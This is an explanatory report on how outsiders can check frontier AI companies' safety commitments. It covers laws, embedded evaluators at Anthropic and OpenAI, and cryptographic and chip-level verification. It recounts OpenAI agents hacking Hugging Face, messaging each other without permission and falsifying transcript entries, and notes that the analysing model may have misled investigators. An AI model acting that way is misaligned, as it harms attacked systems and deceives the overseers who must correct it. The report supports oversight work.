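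Some evidence also suggests that the laws have made companies promise more. METR revised its example framework after California passed SB 53, adding a section on reporting the risks of internal use. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new risk reports broadly match what SB 53 and the European code require. Anthropic might have published them without the laws, but a competitor that would rather keep such assessments private now has to give the authorities something similar.

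Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. On this view, people lose little when a company withdraws a promise it would have broken. The argument is persuasive for promises that were never credible, but weaker for those the company would have kept under pressure from staff and customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of promise a company has withdrawn.

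Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting minimum standards, so that companies couldn't escape a duty by rewriting their frameworks. Legislators would then have to decide what counts as safe enough, which SB 53 leaves to the companies. A bad standard could make them spend money on the wrong tests for years.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power to check on AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

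Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have no fixed federal limit to compare a model with. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could then reject safety claims that lack evidence. But a check at release could come too late if a model causes harm during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

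The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see tests in progress and learn about failures the company would not have reported. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

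## What can outside auditors confirm?

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would work for the government. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed, without waiting for a law, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. What these evaluators can confirm depends on which job they are doing and on the terms they accepted.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use "audit" to mean testing a model, checking that a company followed its own procedure, or judging whether that procedure was adequate. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, and to release none without adequate safeguards. A tester can find out whether the released model gives dangerous advice. Someone with the company's records can find out whether staff ran the tests before launch. Neither could tell from these checks whether the tests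 and safeguards were adequate.

| Job | Evidence | Promises it can help confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally in versions with and without safeguards | "Our model refuses these requests" | What staff did, and how other versions behave |
| Checking compliance | Dated records, test results and interviews | "We will run these tests before release" | Whether the tests were any good |
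| Judging adequacy | Both of the above, plus a standard to judge by | "We will have adequate safeguards" | Whether another expert would agree |

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models. OpenAI has let them examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 their tests covered hacking, deception and laboratory work. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because severe risks can arise before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and rules as much as on the model.

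Compliance checks are better suited to most of the promises in safety frameworks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a developer follows its framework. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in what the reviewer sees and what the public learns. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI in February which safeguards it was using on GPT-5.3-Codex, but the dispute over what the framework required would have remained.

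An outside reviewer can find a company's safety argument inadequate even if the company has kept every procedural promise. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the sample size and the detail and framing of the questions. METR did not find that Anthropic had broken a promise.

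Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, an auditor's verdict on whether safeguards are adequate is an expert opinion, and the public needs to see the evidence behind it. An auditor doesn't need to make that kind of judgement to check whether staff ran a particular test on a particular day.

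### What makes an audit informative

Suppose a developer promises to monitor all its training runs but fails to monitor 2 out of 20. If the developer picks five runs for an auditor to examine, it can leave out both failures. An auditor who picks five at random has about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. The selfish firm that gains 10 from a breach and loses 50 if exposed is deterred when the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent, so the random audit is enough if the finding becomes public. If the developer has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the finding out of the published report, the chance of exposure falls to about 18 per cent, which is just too low.

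The auditor's freedom to choose questions and right to publish both matter, and so does the kind of evidence it receives. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are usually the hardest for a company to tailor, because staff wrote them for another purpose. Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but a company may influence who speaks and what they say.

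A short visit also gives a company time to prepare and covers only a small part of its work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. It proposes starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the aims their developers intended.

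Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. At the lower end, an auditor still has to take many of the company's statements on trust.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed four companies as a whole instead of a single product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. But METR could disclose only the private information that each company approved.

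### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

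Anthropic made broad redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

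Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of the reasons for it. They no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone, but they could not check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public should see more if future reports are published under the narrower terms announced in October.

Even so, METR's access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI research speed-up was to a factor of two, which outsiders could not have learned from the company's public documents. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same risk report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97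 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, so it could correct the record but could not affect what Anthropic did with those models over the summer.

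Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026, it said the requirement did not yet apply to its models, though it was already trying out the process. METR's reviews so far therefore show that Anthropic is willing to accept criticism it could have avoided. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a required review came just before an important release. Anthropic also assesses its own models' abilities, so it has considerable influence over when reviews become compulsory.

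### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman similarly promised evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

| Arrangement | Presence and access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
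| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, test results and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Independent reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to the agreed scope | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions and possible delays |
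| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal tests | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its own report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some published |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each evaluator and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI's managers, it can take the matter to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive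 an unredacted report.

The ban on publishing anything about internal models is a serious limitation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo's terms instead cover what evaluators may do with what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Apollo can't publish a claim based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had skipped a test and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would need records to prove it. Apollo could also say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited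 its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post by a blogger who follows the industry closely, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The evidence so far supports this view. OpenAI has told Transluce that it intends to allow a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, so Altman may still keep his pledge. The agreements match the September Joint Commitment more closely, since it requires an outside auditor or evaluator but not employee-like access.

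The agreement with METR gives the evaluators more freedom than most such agreements do. Within the training run that OpenAI selected, METR sets its own priorities and decides how to search for problems. Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

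### The review of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate what its models did in July. On 26 August it published a 37-page report on the attack on Hugging Face, and two research groups published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, describe their methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

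The auditors and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resembled ones METR had already recommended for such investigations. OpenAI also set the period under review, which formally began on 26 June, but the auditors focused on 7 to 13 July, the dates Greenblatt (2026) gives in a separate summary.

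The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then let them return twice, for a total of six days, and the extra time made a large difference. At first they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI added a set of nearly 1,200, which overlapped with the first. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

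This check is a good model for other audits because it let the investigators test whether OpenAI's selection was nearly complete. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the review showed the incident was much larger than people had believed. About 700 separate agents, running the two models responsible, had joined the attack. About 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, so it is hard to say exactly how much OpenAI would have found or published alone.

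Publishing the two documents together may have suggested that the outside investigators had confirmed OpenAI's account. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Their scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI had separately disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not cover those events either.

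The review was a valuable investigation of what the models did, but none of its seven questions covered whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. It therefore could not settle whether the research model had reached the Critical threshold or whether OpenAI had kept its promises about safeguards.

Unlike a financial auditor, an auditor of an AI company has to ask whether the company's models have altered the evidence, as well as whether the company has. In the review, at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified as experiments. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol was one of the two models involved. They acknowledged that Sol might have misled them.

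METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it at the time either.

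### Can an auditor be independent of a company that lets it in?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

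Anthropic has not so far cut off METR's access for criticizing it publicly. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, received more access in October, and disagreed with Anthropic in print again in November. But neither finding would have forced Anthropic to stop a release. An evaluator that expects to lose its access over a finding with greater consequences for the developer may soften that finding without anyone telling it to.

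Regular publication would make it easier to notice when auditors lose access. If the public expects a report every three months, people will ask why one has not appeared. A company could still cut off the auditors' access and accept the criticism, which might be worth it to hide a serious breach.

Before METR's team started work, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had supported "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time.

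These fears are reasonable. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Letting evaluators work on a company's own equipment reduces this risk, and GovAI lists stronger security among the advantages of embedding them. Redaction is a harder problem, because a trade secret can also be the best evidence of danger.

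The shortage of experts makes it harder for auditors to be independent. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI on the public's behalf, and the people who understand these models best often come from the companies or know people who work there. Money may ease the shortage, and METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. A rule that kept each evaluator at one company would protect secrets but leave fewer experts available to each company.

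Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Claude, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Financial auditing shows how such a conflict can go wrong. The audit firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded by limiting the other services auditors can sell their clients and creating a board to inspect audit firms. A levy on public companies funds most of the board's work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

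In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several rules at once, it is hard to say which mattered most. By contrast, emissions did not measurably fall under the chemical industry's certification scheme, in which companies hired auditors to check management systems.

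A proposed industry standards body could bring some of these rules to AI. It could set minimum terms for access and publication, collect money from every developer, and assign evaluators so that no company picked its own. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. A common standard would make weak agreements easier to recognise.

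The largest developers would probably provide most of an AI standards body's funding and could fill its board with their own people. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. The American nuclear industry's safety body had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and an AI standards body would need similar backing to deal with a company that ignored or expelled its auditors.

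## Can cryptography and hardware prove that a promise was kept?

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to rely on records that OpenAI gave them. Cryptography and secure hardware can supply evidence that a company cannot easily alter, so outsiders depend less on its honesty. Some of these tools are cheap and already in use, but others, including those that might verify a pause in training, are prototypes or proposals.

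### Fixing a document in advance

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file, whether the file is a one-line memo or a model's weights. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If the formula is good, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

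Suppose a developer finishes its plan for testing a new model on 1 March and publishes only the plan's hash. In May it publishes the plan itself, and readers compute the hash themselves. If their hash matches the one from March, the developer had written the plan by 1 March and has not changed it since, so it cannot have lowered the pass mark after seeing a bad score. Readers have to trust only the hash function and whoever recorded the date.

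This takes almost no effort, and Anthropic already does it with software flaws it has found but not yet disclosed. It publishes a hash of each finding and adds details as the disclosure proceeds. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the date the hash first appeared in public.

If a company publishes the hash of a short message such as "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random number to the message before hashing it and reveal the number later. A dishonest company can hash ten different test plans and reveal only the one that its model passed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that AI companies publish hashes of the records of their large training runs, but acknowledges that this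 would not prove they had trained no other models.

### Keeping a history that nobody can rewrite

A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a series of records. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. If anyone later edits or removes an entry, the root no longer matches the one that outsiders saved. In a log of a million entries, the company can prove that a particular entry is present by revealing about 20 hashes, without showing the other entries.

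The technique is mature, and web browsers use public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. The technique's main weakness is that a company might show one log to a regulator and another to the public, so observers have to compare the roots they receive.

A log preserves false entries as well as true ones. It would have exposed later changes to the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but not the false statements that AI agents originally wrote in them.

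### Chips that identify their own software

Remote attestation is a chip's signed statement about its software. It is the basis of Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says the system was meant to solve the problem that security researchers generally cannot verify an ordinary cloud service's promise not to log certain data. OpenAI's customers face the same problem when they rely on its promise of zero data retention.

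Apple's system works roughly as follows:

1. Apple photographs a server's components in high resolution before sealing it, then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It issues a certificate for a secret key that never leaves the server's security chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software and allows only code that Apple has signed.
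3. Apple puts the hash of every release in a tamper-evident public log and publishes the software itself within 90 days.
4. Before sending a request, the user's phone checks the server's certificate and confirms that its software matches a release in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. The server deletes the data after answering, and each restart destroys the keys to anything left in storage.

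Researchers can inspect the software to see whether it secretly keeps data. It has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so an engineer cannot simply copy requests while fixing a fault. This is much better evidence than a privacy policy, though a release could be in use for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it.

Users still have to trust Apple to certify its chips honestly. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. If Apple certified a rigged chip that reported the hash of a genuine release, the user's phone would accept it, and the public log would show nothing wrong.

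Apple has since reduced this dependence for part of the service. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, using chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data now needs attestation based on keys from at least two independent suppliers, so a dishonest supplier could not forge it alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware. It said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

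Someone who can open the server can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between a processor and its memory and worked out some of the encrypted data passing between them. Intel (2025) responded that its security features were not designed to stop this type of physical attack. Apple says it does not rely on those features alone.

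A phone user mostly needs protection from hackers and careless employees, who rarely have time alone with the hardware. A government checking a rival's data centre has a harder problem, because the rival controls physical access to the hardware. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and proposes inspecting chips afterwards for damage.

Attestation could also show that OpenAI's classifiers were running on a classified network, though not what officers did with the model's answers.

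### Proving which model gave an answer

A developer could give auditors a well-behaved model to test and serve customers a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out for a particular answer without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a hash or similar commitment to the weights that the auditors tested. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer from the customer's request.

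The proof expresses the model's billions of additions and multiplications as polynomials, such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 100 can have the same value at no more than 100 points. If the checker picks one point at random from a trillion, a false calculation has at most a one in ten billion chance of passing. Extra random numbers hide the model's weights from the checker.

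A customer who gets such a proof doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware or staff, but producing it takes a lot of computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce a proof for one run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

Proving times have fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports times for a model with 32 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At those rates, a proof covering 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes 15 to 24 seconds. At zkLLM's rate it would take about 16 minutes, although part of the improvement comes from a faster chip. Sable does not yet hide the weights, but a competing system called FlashProve does, with a similar proving time for each parameter the model uses.

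Even at 15 seconds, generating the proof takes very roughly a hundred times as long as the computation it covers. A model of this size needs about 64 trillion calculations to process 1,000 tokens, which a modern AI chip can do in a fraction of a second. Proofs are slower still without a graphics chip. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

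Spot checks take far less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the model. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, and checking takes another 12. But each check reveals a few of the weights and may miss a small change outside that path.

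None of these methods shows that the model is safe. A proof can show that an answer came from the weights that METR or Apollo tested, but the customer still has to rely on those tests. The developer could also run a different model for its own staff, because each proof covers only the answer it comes with.

### Proving how a model was trained

A company that promised not to train on customers' photos would have to prove what happened over months of training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this is much harder than proving how a single answer was produced, because training takes a long time, each step depends on the previous one, and the process often involves chance.

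In ZkAudit, one of the systems in the survey, a company first commits cryptographically to its dataset and final weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the dataset or weights, such as whether the dataset includes a certain book, and receive an answer with proof that it is correct, without seeing the rest of the data or the weights.

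The newest results are still a long way from a full proof for a leading model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer answers a challenge covering 512 tokens. The proof took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. Companies train advanced models on trillions of tokens. At the larger model's speed, covering one trillion would take about 8,000 years of machine time, so a checker would have to rely on samples.

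Rerunning parts of the training takes less computation. In a scheme that Shavit describes, the checker repeats only a few random stretches of the training recorded in the company's log. This would happen on a closed computer cluster that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets.

This scheme is open to the forgery that Thudi and colleagues demonstrated, in which a company swaps incriminating data for a substitute. Shavit suggests that the company commit to its data, in order, before training begins. It would then have to choose any substitutes before knowing what the model's weights would be when training reached them. Committing to the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at a task. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

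### Limiting training by monitoring chips

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Shavit proposed using this to verify limits on training, with measures in three places:

- **On the chip**, built-in software would pause at random moments and save a hash of the weights in memory. The timing has to be unpredictable, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each one.
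- **In the data centre**, the owner would keep training records that explain every saved hash.
- **In the supply chain**, governments would register each chip at the factory and track its owner, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, confirming each serial number, looking for signs of tampering and comparing the saved hashes with the owner's records. A secret training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations, slightly more than the threshold in California's SB 53, would occupy about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the world had 10 million such chips, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. For a run about a thirteenth of that size, they would need to examine about 77,000 a year.

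Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the world for training runs of about 10²⁵ calculations, assuming somewhat faster chips. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, but the number needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, which has already passed 20 million. Shavit's plan would also have to exempt some chips, because nobody had a straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

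Later proposals give the hardware a larger role. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sign statements about the chip's work and could block forbidden jobs. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and might also disable the chip. Chips already in data centres have no such enclosure.

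Sensors outside the chip avoid that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and check it in a secure facility. Passive splitters would copy the light in the optical fibres, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps could not detect a disk that someone carried out of the building.

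An electricity meter may also reveal training. The chips in a large run calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

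Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked best, concealing up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, and in small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power. They did not have measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

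Practical trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says it is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the chips' work. Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms would benefit from more spending on verification, but testing a system and publishing the failures is a good way to find out what works.

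### What a joint pause would need

In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI has since called for developers to slow down together. Such a slowdown would need an agreed limit, a nearly complete count of the chips, a way to monitor them, and enough warning to respond to cheating.

Where to set the limit is partly a political choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them cap the size of training runs, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would monitor clusters with the computing power of as few as 16 H100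 chips.

Finding every cluster of that size looks close to impossible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot the cooling equipment of a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but a centre with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a secret centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is trying to hide it.

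At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about four months, and 100,000 could do it in 12 days. Real training is slower, but a hidden centre of this size could still break most of the proposed limits. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, and employees might report such sites.

Chips could help reveal their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges this method feasible at a significant cost and useful for generating leads about smugglers. It warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention and recommends physical inspections as well.

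A durable pause would also have to cover research. If scientists find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on calculations becomes ten times looser in practice. Research ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready to use.

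A pause on AI training also becomes harder to verify the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a pause in which the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. It points out that computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up with the paused models. Suppose a secret project would need a year at the start of the pause, and its available computing power doubles every year. Two years later it would need about three months, so an inspection every six months could come too late.

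A pause limited to American companies would be easier to verify, because one government could demand records from all of them and visit their data centres, but it would not reassure anyone worried about China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about controls built into chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a modest first step, rival governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are.

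### The records that are not in the sample

Most of these schemes rely on random samples. Suppose a developer promises to monitor every internal test of its models and keeps 10,000 records, of which 100, or 1 per cent, show a breach. An auditor picks 300 at random. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent.

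Suppose the developer never enters 90 of the 100 breaches in the log. Only 10 of the remaining 9,910 records show a breach, and the auditor's chance of finding one falls to about 26 per cent. If the developer leaves out all 100, the chance is zero, even if the auditor reads every record. The log can be tamper-evident in both cases. An auditor who didn't know about the omissions would still report 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the tests involved a breach.

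An auditor can find what is missing only with a count that the developer does not control. If a log must have one entry for every hour, the auditor can see when an entry is missing. Shavit's scheme starts at the chip factories to get such a count of chips, and a proof of secure erasure depends on knowing exactly how much a device can store. Nobody has a comparable count of the copies of a file, or of the conversations in which managers agreed to skip a test.

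Cryptography and secure hardware can prove statements about a machine, file or log that an outsider already knows about, but not that no other machine, copy or log exists. A registry of chips partly solves this problem for large training runs, because they need so much equipment, but it does little to verify that someone kept a promise to delete a photo.

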